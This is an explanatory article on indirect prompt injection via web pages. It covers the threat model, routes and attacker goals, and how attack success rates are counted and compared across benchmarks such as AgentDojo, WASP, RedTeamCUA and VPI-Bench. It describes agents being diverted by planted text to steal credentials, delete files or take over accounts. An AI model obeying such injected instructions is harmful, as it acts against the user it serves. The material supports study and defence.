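# Indirect prompt injection through web content: the threat model, measured attack success rates and tested defences

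## How instructions on a web page reach and redirect a language model

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other software built around a large language model. An attacker writes instructions into material that the model will read, such as a web page, an email or a shared document. The model then follows those instructions instead of the ones its user or developer gave it. The attacker does not need to contact the victim, because the attack can work through a public web page if a model eventually reads it.

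Chatbots now routinely search the web before they answer, and agents (language models connected to tools that let them act) open pages, fill in forms, send messages and run code. Both feed text written by strangers to a model that is useful because it follows written instructions.

The name dates from 2022. On 11 September of that year Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, an OpenAI model, had orders to translate a passage into French, and the passage contained an order of its own. GPT-3 dropped the translation and did what the passage asked. The next day the software developer Simon Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed calling this "prompt injection". (The phrase had already turned up on Twitter that May.)

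In Goodside's examples the attacker was whoever supplied the input. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that an outsider could attack an innocent user by leaving instructions where the model would later fetch them. They named this variant indirect prompt injection and tried it on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, and on mock applications they built with search, email and memory. Their demonstrations used prepared content and showed that the attack is possible, but did not measure how often it works.

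### One stream of text

When someone asks an assistant about a web page, the application gives the language model the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, the user's request and the text of the page. Everything "gets glued together into a sequence of tokens" (Willison, 2025, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*). Tokens are the word fragments that the model works on. The model then repeatedly predicts the next token from everything that came before.

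Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a field meant for data, such as a username, and the software runs it. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so the database engine never interprets the data as a command. In 2022 Willison hoped for a language model with two such inputs, but by April 2023 he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current architectures. In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison had become dangerous because it leads engineers to expect a similar fix, when inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'".

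Developers wrap each part of a chat model's input in tags that give its role: system, user, assistant, the model's own reasoning, or tool output, which includes fetched web pages. They then train the model to rank instructions by source. OpenAI calls its ranking the chain of command, and its *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains how each instruction gets an authority level. The first version of those rules, which *On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes, put tools at the bottom and required models to treat any instruction inside a tool's output as information. Under those rules, a web page has no authority. But the tags are tokens in the same stream as the rest of the input, and the model's tendency to follow them comes from training, with no separate mechanism to enforce it.

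Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured the strength of this habit in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of the five role tags and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the model's internal activations which tag surrounded a given token. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. They then ran it on a short chat about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). On average, the probe gave the model's reasoning passages an 85 percent probability of being reasoning with the tags in place, 83 percent with every tag removed, and 85 percent with the whole chat inside user tags.

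The same thing happened with text that sounds like a user but sits inside tool tags, as an instruction on a web page would. In four models, the probe gave this text a 9 to 20 percent probability of being tool output, when it should have been near 100 percent if the models relied on tags. The models were inferring who was speaking mostly from how the text sounded. This confusion correlated with attack success. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out private data, the success rate rose from 2 percent where the probe measured the least confusion to 70 percent where it measured the most. The correlation comes from one kind of task, and the probe needs access to a model's internals, which outsiders don't have for closed models. Still, it offers a good explanation of why labelling text as web content protects less than one would expect.

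Ye and colleagues also distinguish two reasons why a model might ignore an injected instruction. The model may detect that the text came from a web page, in which case the wording makes no difference. Or it may match the text to attacks from its training, in which case an unfamiliar attack can succeed. They think current defences rely mostly on matching familiar attacks. If so, a good score on known attacks is weak evidence that a defence will stop new ones.

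Experts disagree about whether the gap can be closed. David C thinks it very possible that prompt injection will never be completely fixed. A standard model represents a word with the same numbers whether it belongs to an instruction or to data. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes changing the architecture to rotate the representation of data, so that the two differ in the model's input. The modified models distinguished instructions from data better, even without dedicated safety training. OpenAI's security staff see the problem as closer to fraud against an employee. In *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), they report that effective attacks have moved from blunt orders towards plausible, manipulative text, and that detecting such an attack is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

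Filtering instructions out of web pages is also difficult because an agent should follow some of them. An agent that books a train has to enter a date of birth when the page asks for one, and an agent that installs software has to follow the installation guide. Even if orders were perfectly separated from data, the model would still have to decide which parts of the data to act on. The browser company Brave says in *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI* that a model's readiness to follow instructions makes it both useful and vulnerable.

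### A page summary, step by step

Suppose a user opens an article about pruning roses and asks the browser's assistant to summarise it. The site's owner has added a sentence to the page, perhaps where no visitor would look, asking any AI that summarises the article to finish with the word "banana". The assistant's software fetches the page, converts it to text, adds the text to the user's request and passes both to the model. The model receives a request for a summary and, some hundreds of words later, what looks like a further instruction about how to write it. It writes three sentences about roses and ends with "banana". The user never saw the instruction and doesn't know why the word is there.

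The software fetched the right page and the model followed instructions, both as designed, but no step in this chain checked who the instructions came from.

Researchers at Brave got much the same result in 2026 from Cotypist, a program that suggests a Mac user's next words. After they planted an instruction in a local document, Cotypist suggested BANANA to someone typing about the weather in London. They also asked Mozilla's Tabstack, a service through which agents use the web, to summarise a page. Planted text led the agent to skip the summary and submit its conversation history to a form the researchers controlled. Mozilla confirmed a fix within three weeks. The Tabstack attack was more harmful mainly because Tabstack could act, whereas Cotypist could only suggest words.

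Because a model's output involves chance, the same page can fail to redirect it on one attempt and succeed on the next. Researchers therefore repeat each attack and report the share of attempts that succeed.

### Jailbreaks, direct injection and indirect injection

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce or do what its safety training forbids, and the person typing it usually wants that result. OpenAI's October 2025 rules require its models to obey users and developers except in specific categories that call for refusal or a safer answer (OpenAI, 2025). A jailbreak is meant to get around those exceptions, while prompt injection targets how the model ranks sources, which determines whose instructions it follows.

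Prompt injection is direct when the user is the attacker. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines direct injection as an attack in which the user supplies instructions that the application appends to more trusted ones, such as the developer's. For example, a customer might persuade a shop's chatbot to break the shop's rules, which harms the shop. In indirect injection, a third party writes the injected text, and the user is generally the victim.

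To distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking, Willison (2024), quoted in *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, says that an attack is prompt injection only if it involves trusted text joined to untrusted text. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* points out that two standard references, OWASP's list of top risks for language model applications and MITRE's ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI, instead classify jailbreaking under prompt injection. Willison objects to merging the terms because developers who mistake prompt injection for jailbreaking tend to dismiss it. They think a chatbot that recites a napalm recipe embarrasses the model's maker but doesn't affect them.

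Many injected instructions break no safety rule. Assistants routinely send emails and recommend products, and sending one more email is forbidden only because the user didn't ask for it, so training a model to refuse dangerous requests does little to help. But a web page can also carry a jailbreak, so prompt injection and jailbreaking sometimes overlap. In early 2023, Greshake and colleagues found that Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed jailbreak text into the chat window, where the filter was applied, but complied when similar text arrived through a web page.

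### Three routes to the model

Search and retrieval is the oldest route. The software runs a query and pastes passages from the results into the model's input before it answers, as Marginal Revolution's *The game theory of prompt injections* (2023) described for Bing. The user doesn't choose the pages and may never look at them. The attacker has to get a page into the results, and its text then sits beside passages from other sites that may contradict it. Retrieval from a company's own document store works the same way.

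A user or an agent can also name a particular page, which the software fetches and converts to text. Search ranking then no longer matters, and the model receives far more of what the attacker wrote. Web pages contain text that visitors don't see, including code comments and descriptive metadata, and the conversion determines how much of it reaches the model. Greshake and colleagues found that Bing Chat, running in a sidebar of the Edge browser, took up instructions that were invisible on the page. Conversion can also remove useful clues. In controlled trials of 13 models, reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026), the models complied with injected instructions less often when the page kept its structure than when the software had flattened it to plain text.

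Browser agents go further and operate the page. The agent receives either the page's structure, with its buttons, fields and text, or a screenshot. It picks an action, receives the resulting page, and repeats this until the task is done. Each new page may contain an injection, which the agent can act on immediately by clicking or typing. Screenshots can carry injections too, because models also read text in images. In October 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a plain request on a web page could get Anthropic's Claude, while it was operating a desktop computer, to download and start a program.

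### Who writes the text

Anyone who can put text on a web page can try to redirect a language model that reads it. This includes the site's owner and, on most large sites, other people who post comments, listings and reviews. It also includes advertisers, whose text the owner may not have read. Someone who has broken into the site can write anything the owner could.

Khodayari and colleagues sorted 12,075 injected instructions from a large public crawl of the web by who had put them there. Site operators accounted for 80.6 percent, people who post material such as job advertisements on someone else's platform for 17.6 percent, and commenters and other users for 1.8 percent. Counting instructions understates the commenters' share, because one operator can put the same instruction on thousands of pages. By host (roughly, by website), the operators' share drops to 179 of 285, or 63 percent,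 and the commenters' share rises to 81, or 28 percent. Many of the operators wanted to keep AI crawlers away from their content, which is not an attack in the usual sense. The study has no separate category for advertisers or intruders, and it would probably have attributed an intruder's text to the site operator.

A site's good reputation is little guarantee that an agent can read its pages safely. OpenAI's example of an early injection is an edited Wikipedia article.

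### What the attacker knows and wants

According to the OECD's policy catalogue, NIST classifies attackers on AI systems by their goals, their capabilities and access, and their knowledge of the system. An attacker who writes a hostile web page starts with little access or knowledge. They can't see the developer's instructions, the user's request or the rest of the conversation, can't control when a model will visit, and get no response unless the attack itself sends one back.

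These handicaps are less serious than they appear. Greshake and colleagues judged that the attack takes less skill and money than most attacks on machine learning, and almost no knowledge of the model, because the attacker writes the instructions in ordinary language. The attacker can often open an account with the same product and practise. Not knowing the user's request still limits the attacker. OpenAI reports that a 2025 attack on ChatGPT, delivered by email, worked half the time in testing, but the test used one long, specific user request that suited the attack well.

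Making a model give false answers requires fewer product features than an attacker's other goals, since even a chatbot without tools can give them. Greshake and colleagues got Bing Chat to summarise search results wrongly and to slant its answers towards a political persona. They worried that people would believe these answers because Bing Chat sounded confident and cited sources. An attacker could use the same method to make a chatbot advertise a product, hide a source or recommend a fraudulent site.

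Data theft is more direct. In one Bing Chat session, a researcher played a journalist, and the chatbot moved from small talk about the next day's plans to asking whether the journalist wrote under a real name. The planted instruction had stated only the aim, and the model generated the approach itself. This suggests that more capable models could make this kind of attack easier to write, whether or not they resist it better.

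Planted instructions can also cause unwanted actions. A mock email assistant forwarded the planted message to the contacts in its address book, as a computer worm would. A mock assistant with long-term memory stored part of the attack and was compromised again in a later session, after a reset, when the user asked it to recall their last conversation. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, regards delayed effects like this as a distinct danger of agents, because a page retrieved in a routine search can alter the agent's behaviour in an unrelated session weeks later.

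Disruption, finally, means making the assistant slow or useless, or quietly spoiling its searches. Greshake and colleagues' attacks on GitHub Copilot, which completes programmers' code, were much less effective inside larger programs, where the planted text was a small part of the model's input.

### The lethal trifecta

Whether a successful injection can steal data depends on the agent's capabilities. In June 2025 Willison listed three that together make theft possible, and called them the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. For example, an assistant that can read a user's mailbox and browse the web might follow instructions on a page to find a password-reset message and send it to the attacker.

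That theft requires all three conditions. An assistant that reads only the user's own notes is never exposed to the attacker's text. One with no access to private data has nothing worth stealing. One that can't send data out may still produce a strange answer, but only the user receives it. The combination is dangerous because it lets the attacker act through the model with the user's permissions. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, and David C describes language models as "inherently confusable" deputies.

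The ability to send data out is the easiest of the three to overlook. An agent can do it by sending an email, but also by loading an image or opening a link, because a web address can carry information to whoever runs the server. A browser agent logged in to its user's accounts therefore has all three, and coding tools can too. In a 2025 demonstration by the firm PromptArmor, which Willison reported, a doctored integration guide on the web led Gemini, in Google's Antigravity programming tool, to collect credentials and send them out through a browser.

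According to Willison, vendors who learn of such a flaw usually block the route by which data gets out, but the model remains as easy to redirect as before. This works when one company controls every part of the product. It doesn't help people who combine tools from several suppliers, because one tool may supply the private data and another the route out, and no single vendor sees the combination. The "Agents Rule of Two", a later guideline that Willison covered, also uses three properties, including untrusted input and access to private data. It calls for human approval or another reliable check when an agent needs all three in one session.

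The trifecta covers only data theft, and an agent that lacks one of its three elements can still do damage. A search assistant with no private data can give its user a false answer, and an agent with permission to delete files can delete the wrong ones without an outside connection. OpenAI uses two broader terms from security engineering. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the system, and a sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Every product that reads the open web has a source, but the sinks vary between products.

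## What an attack success rate counts

An attack success rate (ASR) is the share of trials in which the attacker reached the goal. Studies define a trial differently, so the same set of test runs can produce several correct but very different percentages.

Agent tests usually consist of prepared scenarios, each with a task for the agent, the pages or files it will work on, and a goal for the attacker, such as obtaining a private file. The tester runs each scenario several times. The attempt-level rate is the share of all runs in which the attack succeeds, and the scenario-level rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one run succeeds. If a tester runs ten scenarios ten times each, and the attack succeeds once in each of five scenarios and never in the others, the attempt-level rate is 5 in 100, or 5 percent, and the scenario-level rate is 5 in 10, or 50 percent. Testers also report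 the chance that an attacker who can try k times succeeds at least once.

Jailbreak researchers use other counting rules. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) describes one in which the attacker tries several versions of an attack and succeeds if any of them works. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a success only when all k attempts succeed, which identifies reliable attacks. Over three attempts, an attack that works half the time scores 12.5 percent if all must succeed and 87.5 percent if one success is enough.

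### From one attempt to many

Suppose every attempt succeeds with the same probability p and no attempt affects another. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If every attempt has the same independent 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 90 attempts succeeds is about 60 percent, as Nguyen, Menon and colleagues calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026).

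Some published comparisons ignore this. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined a study that reported success rates of 89 percent for a new jailbreak method and 31 percent for an older one against the same model. The older method got one response per request, while the new one got 392 and needed only one of them to pass. Under that rule, a request with a 1 percent chance per response would pass 98 percent of the time. They also sent requests without any jailbreak to a small Llama 2 model, 50 times each, with the output's randomness turned up. This succeeded for 83 percent of requests. In an earlier study with a slightly different judge, most purpose-built jailbreaks had scored below 60 percent on that model.

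### Two worked examples

Measured results depart from the formula. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, includes a test of browser agents on 129 scenarios with ten attempts at each. (A system card is the report a developer publishes on the testing of a model at its release.) An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, ran with thinking, meaning that it reasoned in writing before acting, and without safeguards. The attack succeeded in 31.5 percent of attempts. With p = 0.315 and k = 10, the formula gives

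1 − 0.685^10 ≈ 0.98

If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed in every scenario, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in ten attempts in about 126 of the 129 scenarios. The attacker did so in 81 scenarios (63 percent) and failed all ten times in the other 48.

About 406 of the 1,290 attempts against Opus 4.8 (31.5 percent) succeeded, all of them in those 81 scenarios. Attacks in those scenarios therefore succeeded about half the time on average, while every attempt in the other scenarios failed.

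Anthropic also gives figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. An attacker succeeded 3.1 percent of the time with a single attempt and 20.0 percent of the time with 15 attempts. The formula predicts 1 − 0.969^15, or about 38 percent, nearly twice the measured figure.

Clustering has this effect because extra attempts add nothing in a scenario where attacks always succeed or never do. If, for example, attacks always succeed in three scenarios out of ten and never in the other seven, the attempt-level and scenario-level rates are both 30 percent, however many attempts are made. If each attempt instead has a 30 percent chance of success in every scenario, ten attempts per scenario will succeed at least once in about 97 percent of scenarios. Real tests lie somewhere between these cases, and any variation in success rates between scenarios lowers the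 scenario-level rate below the formula's prediction. Reusing one attack text would also make a scenario's ten results more alike, and Anthropic does not say whether it did this.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, built this unevenness into a forecast for jailbreaks. They gave each request its own success probability and assumed that these probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For a large number of attempts N, the success rate is then approximately

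1 − C × N^(−α)

where C is a constant that depends on α and β. A small α means that many requests have a success probability near zero, so the rate climbs slowly. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of less than 2 points, where a simpler method missed by 12. They also found that rankings can flip. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one jailbreak method led when each had a single attempt, and another had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

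The right rate depends on the question. If many users each meet one attack, the attempt-level rate gives the expected number of victims, and clustering does not change that number. The rate within k attempts measures the risk from a persistent attacker with one target. The scenario-level rate shows how many kinds of task have a working attack. In the July browser test without safeguards, Opus 5 failed in about four times as many attempts as Sonnet 5 (3.70 against 0.93 percent, both with thinking) but in only two more scenarios (11 against 9).

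### Other choices that move a rate

An agent can follow an injection only after reading it. If the agent takes another route through a site and misses the hostile page, the tester can count the run as a failed attack or leave it out. When half the runs miss the page, counting them gives half the success rate that leaving them out would. Anthropic chose its browser scenarios so that the model always views the attack. In an earlier browser test, published at the launch of Claude Opus 4.5, it divided the number of successful attacks by the number each model encountered. Both tests measure how often attacks succeed once the model has seen them, but a user's overall risk also depends on how often the model sees one.

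The tester also has to decide what counts as reaching the goal. Suppose an injection tells an agent to find a password-reset message and forward it. The agent might search the mailbox and stop, draft the email and ask for confirmation, or send it. Counting any step towards the goal gives a higher rate than counting only sent emails. A stricter test can also count the attack as a failure if the agent sends the email and then tells its user.

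The choice of judge can matter even more. Nguyen and colleagues tried eight jailbreak methods on three small open-weight models and scored the responses with three automatic judges. One method, which relied on translation, had a success rate of 96.0 percent under a judge that checked only for the absence of refusal phrases, but 2.7 percent under a language model that checked for a specific and convincing answer. In 31 of the 50 responses they reviewed from one of the three models, the model had only translated the request back into English.

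Tests of web agents can use a more reliable check, because sending an email or pressing a button leaves a trace. In Anthropic's browser test, a program inside each environment checked whether the injection had worked. When the judge is a language model, its errors may vary with the model under test. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge classifies about 80 percent of each system's outputs correctly. The measured rate is 46 percent for one system, where the judge misses more successful attacks, and 60 percent for the other, where it raises more false alarms.

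False alarms distort low rates most. If an attack succeeds in 0.2 percent of attempts and the judge wrongly marks 1 percent of the failures as successes, the measured rate will be about 1.2 percent, six times the true rate. An agent may also take the forbidden action without any attack. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) allows for this by reporting how often a model gives unsafe responses to the unmodified requests. The equivalent for a web agent would be to run the same task with the injection removed.

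An attack success rate depends heavily on what the attacker knows. In Anthropic's coding tests, an automated attacker trains on the same 40 scenarios later used in the test, then gets 200 attempts at each. Anthropic calls this deliberately permissive, since real attackers usually don't know the target's set-up and each further attempt makes detection more likely. But a low rate under permissive rules may only mean that the attacker was weak. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, reports that giving the attacker longer and more varied training raised Opus 5's attempt-level rate on those 40 scenarios from 2.68 to 90.93 percent.

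Safeguards can change a rate just as much. In the browser test, Opus 4.8's rate fell from 31.5 percent to 0.08 percent with Anthropic's strongest safeguards. The higher figure is for the model without safeguards, which no customer of that product uses because some safeguards always run. On the Gray Swan benchmark in July, the Claude models ran without additional safeguards, while other companies' models ran in their public versions, which may have included some. That difference could only have helped the other companies, so it doesn't explain Claude's lead.

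The selection of attacks can favour one model over another. Gray Swan's attacks for the July benchmark came from a public competition. The organisers removed duplicates and kept 1,130 attacks that had worked across several models, which makes the set harder than a random sample. It is harder still for the models used in the competition, because competitors fitted their attacks to those models. In its June system card for Sonnet 5, Anthropic marks such results as not directly comparable with the rest. The selection also changes over time. The attack success rate against Opus 5 within 15 attempts was 2.0 percent in July and 4.8 percent in September, when the benchmark had grown to 1,804 attacks and an older model answered some of the requests.

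Testing only one version of an attack can understate its success rate. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found that all tested versions of a jailbreak together succeeded on a share of requests 18 to 33 percentage points higher than the best single version did.

These choices make it hard to combine results from different tests. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) catalogued 40 benchmarks and concluded that their incompatible metrics limit comparison. They ran twelve models through four of the benchmarks and found no sign that the rankings agreed (Kendall's W was 0.10, on a scale from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement). Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between the models, though, because the four benchmarks covered different risks.

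### Low rates at scale

At the launch of Opus 4.5, Anthropic wrote that a 1 percent attack success rate "still represents meaningful risk". As a hypothetical example, if a company's agents read 10 million web pages a day and one page in 10,000 carries an injection aimed at them, they encounter 1,000 injections a day. At a 1 percent success rate, ten attacks succeed every day, or about 3,650 a year. At 0.1 percent, one still succeeds every day. Under the same assumptions, a single user's agent that reads 100 pages a day encounters three or four injections a year, and at a 1 percent success rate the chance that at least one succeeds is just under 4 percent.

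Clustering makes the average less reassuring because an attacker who finds a text that works half the time in some common situation can put it on many pages. Agents that encounter it in that situation will fail at that text's rate, which may be far above the published average. The damage also depends on how quickly a developer notices the attack and blocks it.

A measured rate of zero does not establish that the true rate is zero. With safeguards on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of the 129 browser scenarios. If the true scenario-level rate were 2.3 percent, a test of that size would still record no successful attacks about one time in twenty. This calculation assumes that the scenarios are a random sample of what agents will meet, but Anthropic picked them.

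### What to check before comparing two rates

- Does each rate count attempts or scenarios, and how many attempts did the attacker get?
- Do the trials include runs in which the agent never saw the attack?
- What did the agent have to do for the attack to succeed, and who or what judged it?
- Could the attacker practise on the test scenarios or adapt to the model's responses?
- Which safeguards were on?
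- Where did the attacks come from, and did anyone develop them against one of the models in the comparison?
- How many scenarios, as well as attempts, lie behind each figure?

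## Tests of web agents with fixed attacks

Many tests of web agents use a fixed attack set, a list of attacks that researchers write in advance and run unchanged against every model. Anyone can easily repeat such a test on a new model and compare the result with those of older models.

### The parts of a fixed test

AgentDojo, a test from 2024, has a typical setup. In one task, a user asks the agent to look up a Paris hotel and book a room if its rating is above 4. The agent works with simulated booking tools. The testers have planted an instruction that serves an attacker in the data those tools return, for example to reserve a room at a different hotel. After the run, a program checks the simulated bookings to see whether the agent did what the user wanted and, separately, whether it did what the attacker wanted.

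The two checks are separate because an agent that does nothing resists every attack. Testers therefore report utility, the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes, alongside the attack success rate. They measure utility with and without the injections, since a failed attack can still disrupt the user's task. In *INFUSE* (2026), a test with 40 tasks, GPT-4o-mini's utility fell from 77.5 to 62.6 percent under attack when a language model judged the runs. With executable checks, the figures were 37.5 and 31.7 percent, so the scoring method changed measured utility more than the attack did.

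Many tests leave utility out. Of the 40 agent safety benchmarks that Li and colleagues catalogued, 24 report only safety.

### Early tests and saturation

Zhan and colleagues released InjecAgent in 2024. It gives an agent simulated tool output containing an injection that aims either to cause direct harm or to steal data. According to Li and colleagues, GPT-4 was vulnerable 24 to 47 percent of the time.

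Debenedetti and colleagues published AgentDojo the same year. Its original tasks cover office work, Slack messaging, travel and banking. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a version in a public collection of AI tests, has 96 user tasks and 35 attacker goals in those four areas. Invariant Labs, a security company, describes AgentDojo as a flexible framework rather than a static benchmark, but the scores people usually compare come from one standard attack. On AgentDojo's leaderboard, that attack succeeded 47.7 percent of the time against the May 2024 version of GPT-4o and 7.3 percent of the time against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. Claude also completed more of the user tasks under attack, 77 percent compared with 50 percent for GPT-4o. The U.S. AI Safety Institute extended the benchmark in *AgentDojo-Inspect*, and VentureBeat reports that Meta used AgentDojo to test a defence.

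InjecAgent has since become too easy for most models. Li and colleagues ran 50 of its cases on twelve recent models, using the version with stronger attacks because the basic attacks almost never succeeded. Ten models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and the small open-weight gpt-oss-20b, followed none of the injections. Grok 4.20 followed one, and Llama 4 Maverick followed 42 percent.

A benchmark is saturated when most models score so well that it can no longer distinguish between them. Those models may still be vulnerable, since zero successful attacks in 50 cases is consistent with a true success rate of up to 7 percent, even against the same kind of attack. Many attacks still succeed in newer fixed tests. In *INFUSE*, published in October 2026, 19.6 percent of attack runs succeeded according to the language model judge and 15.4 percent according to the rule-based check, although some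 of the models were old.

Developers and outside testers have responded by looking for new attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a contest held with leading developers and says the resulting benchmark will be updated regularly as threats change.

### Attacks that begin but do not finish

Early tests also had unrealistic threat models. In InjecAgent, for example, attackers wanted to cause financial or physical harm, but the simulated agent had no means of causing it. Other tests let the attacker control an entire web page, but someone who controls a shop's checkout page can already collect card numbers from every visitor without hijacking an agent.

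Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) tried to fix both problems in *WASP*. They used working copies of Reddit and GitLab, a site where programmers share code, and filled them with real pages. The attacker could do only what any account holder can, such as write a post, open an issue or add a comment. The user's requests were easy, such as commenting on a post. The 21 attacker goals included deleting the user's project, changing the account's email address and making the attacker an owner of the project. With two user requests on each site and two forms of attack, this came to 84 tasks.

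Each run received two scores. For the first, a language model read the agent's reasoning and actions and decided whether the agent had turned away from the user's request. For the second, a program checked the site to see whether the attacker had achieved their goal. The results below are percentages of the 84 tasks. They come from tests in which the attacker knew what the user had asked for, which real attackers often don't know.

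| Model and input | Agent diverted | Attacker's goal completed | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, text | 34.5 | 2.4 | 75.0 |
| GPT-4o, text | 32.1 | 1.2 | 82.1 |
| GPT-4o, text and screenshots | 42.9 | 3.6 | 69.0 |
| o1, text | 85.7 | 16.7 | 70.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, screenshots | 58.3 | 6.0 | 56.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, screenshots | 53.6 | 3.6 | 60.7 |

The attacks diverted o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, in 72 tasks, but it completed the attacker's goal in only 14. The other agents in the table completed the attacker's goal in one to five tasks. o1 was the most easily diverted, even though OpenAI had trained it to give text from tools the lowest authority and the web pages reached it only as tool output. When the testers moved its standing instructions from the system role to the developer role, its diversion rate fell from 85.7 to 58.3 percent, but its completion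 rate barely changed.

Most of these agents completed few attacks, a result Evtimov and colleagues call "security by incompetence" rather than evidence of safety. They reviewed one GPT-4o agent's runs by hand and found that in nearly half, its first action after reading the injection served the attacker. It occasionally returned to the user's request, but it often made irrelevant clicks while its written reasoning was still about the attacker's goal. The agents were also poor at ordinary work, and those tested on a standard set of tasks for the same two sites, without injections, completed between 2 and 21 percent. The best of them was o1, which was also the best at finishing attacks.

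If the agents' clumsiness protects users, that protection should disappear as agents improve. The other reading still has some merit, because an agent that returns to its task has in a sense recovered, and a user who loses nothing may not care why.

In *RedTeamCUA*, Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested prompt injection on agents that operate a whole computer and see it through screenshots. They connected a simulated Linux machine to copies of a forum, a chat service and a file-sharing site, and combined nine user requests with 24 attacker goals to make 864 examples. The main test started the agent on the page containing the injection, so that failing to find the page wouldn't be counted as resisting the attack. An attack counted as successful if it worked in any of three runs. GPT-4o attempted the attacker's task in 92.5 percent of examples and completed it in 66.2 percent. The figures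 were 64.4 and 42.9 percent for the computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 14.1 and 7.6 percent for OpenAI's Operator.

The difficulty of the attacker's task explains much of the gap. On the forum, GPT-4o tried to send out the user's private files in 88 percent of the relevant examples but never succeeded. Attacks that tampered with the user's data, often by deleting a file, succeeded on the same forum 90 percent of the time.

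Liao and colleagues later took 50 of the examples that had worked most often and ran them from the beginning of the task, also testing newer Claude models. They read each run to see why the attack had failed. The figures for four of the agents are counts of runs.

| Claude model | Never reached the injection | Ignored it | Identified it as an attack | Tried and failed | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
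| Sonnet 3.7 | 15 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 25 of 50 |
| Opus 4 | 11 | 9 | 0 | 6 | 24 of 50 |
| Opus 4.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 38 of 46 |
| Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 of 50 |

Of the 25 attacks that failed against Sonnet 3.7, 22 failed because the model got lost or made mistakes carrying them out, so most of its apparent safety came from lack of skill. Opus 4.5 rarely had either problem, and the attack success rate rose to 83 percent, as Evtimov and colleagues' explanation predicts. Opus 4.6 was more capable still, but it recognised half of the attacks and said so in its reasoning, so lack of skill explains none of its apparent safety.

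The 50 examples were unusually effective attacks, so Opus 4.6's 50 percent rate does not indicate the average risk. The attacks were also old by the time Opus 4.6 appeared, and it may have resisted some of them because their wording was familiar, which is the weaker kind of resistance that Ye and colleagues describe.

Operator's low rate came from its built-in checks, which stopped to consult the user in 33 of the 50 runs. Attacks succeeded in five runs, but that rose to 21 when the testers simulated a user who approves everything. The checks offer protection, but they depend on the user paying attention.

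### Pop-ups and fake login pages

Many harmful actions take only a few clicks, so an agent's clumsiness offers little protection against them. In *VPI-Bench*, Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025) tested attacks plainly visible on the screen, assuming the user had walked away. They built 306 test cases on imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, a messaging service and an email client. Six models ran in Browser Use, an open-source program that lets a model operate a browser, and two Claude models ran in Anthropic's computer-use software. Three language models voted on whether each agent had attempted and completed the attacker's task.

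On the three sites with pop-ups, the browser agents attempted the attacker's task in at least 94 percent of cases. GPT-5 completed it in 96.5 percent of the Amazon and BBC cases and 84.2 percent of the Booking.com cases, but in only 50 percent of the email cases. The user's request also made a large difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task 97 percent of the time when the user wanted replies to emails but 17 percent of the time when the user wanted only a summary, so a test built entirely from summaries would have made it look much safer.

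Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed every Amazon attack in Browser Use but only 31.7 percent in Anthropic's computer-use software. Cao and colleagues attribute the lower rate to Anthropic's additional defences. The rates aren't directly comparable, because the two programs faced different cases, and those for computer use often involved files or commands on the user's machine. Harder tasks could explain some of the fall in completed attacks, but they explain less well why the share of attacks attempted also fell, from 100 to 47.8 percent.

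Evtimov and colleagues question how realistic the pop-ups are, because an outsider usually can't add one to somebody else's site. Cao and colleagues treat their pop-ups as advertisements, and point out that sellers control their own shop pages and that anyone can send an email.

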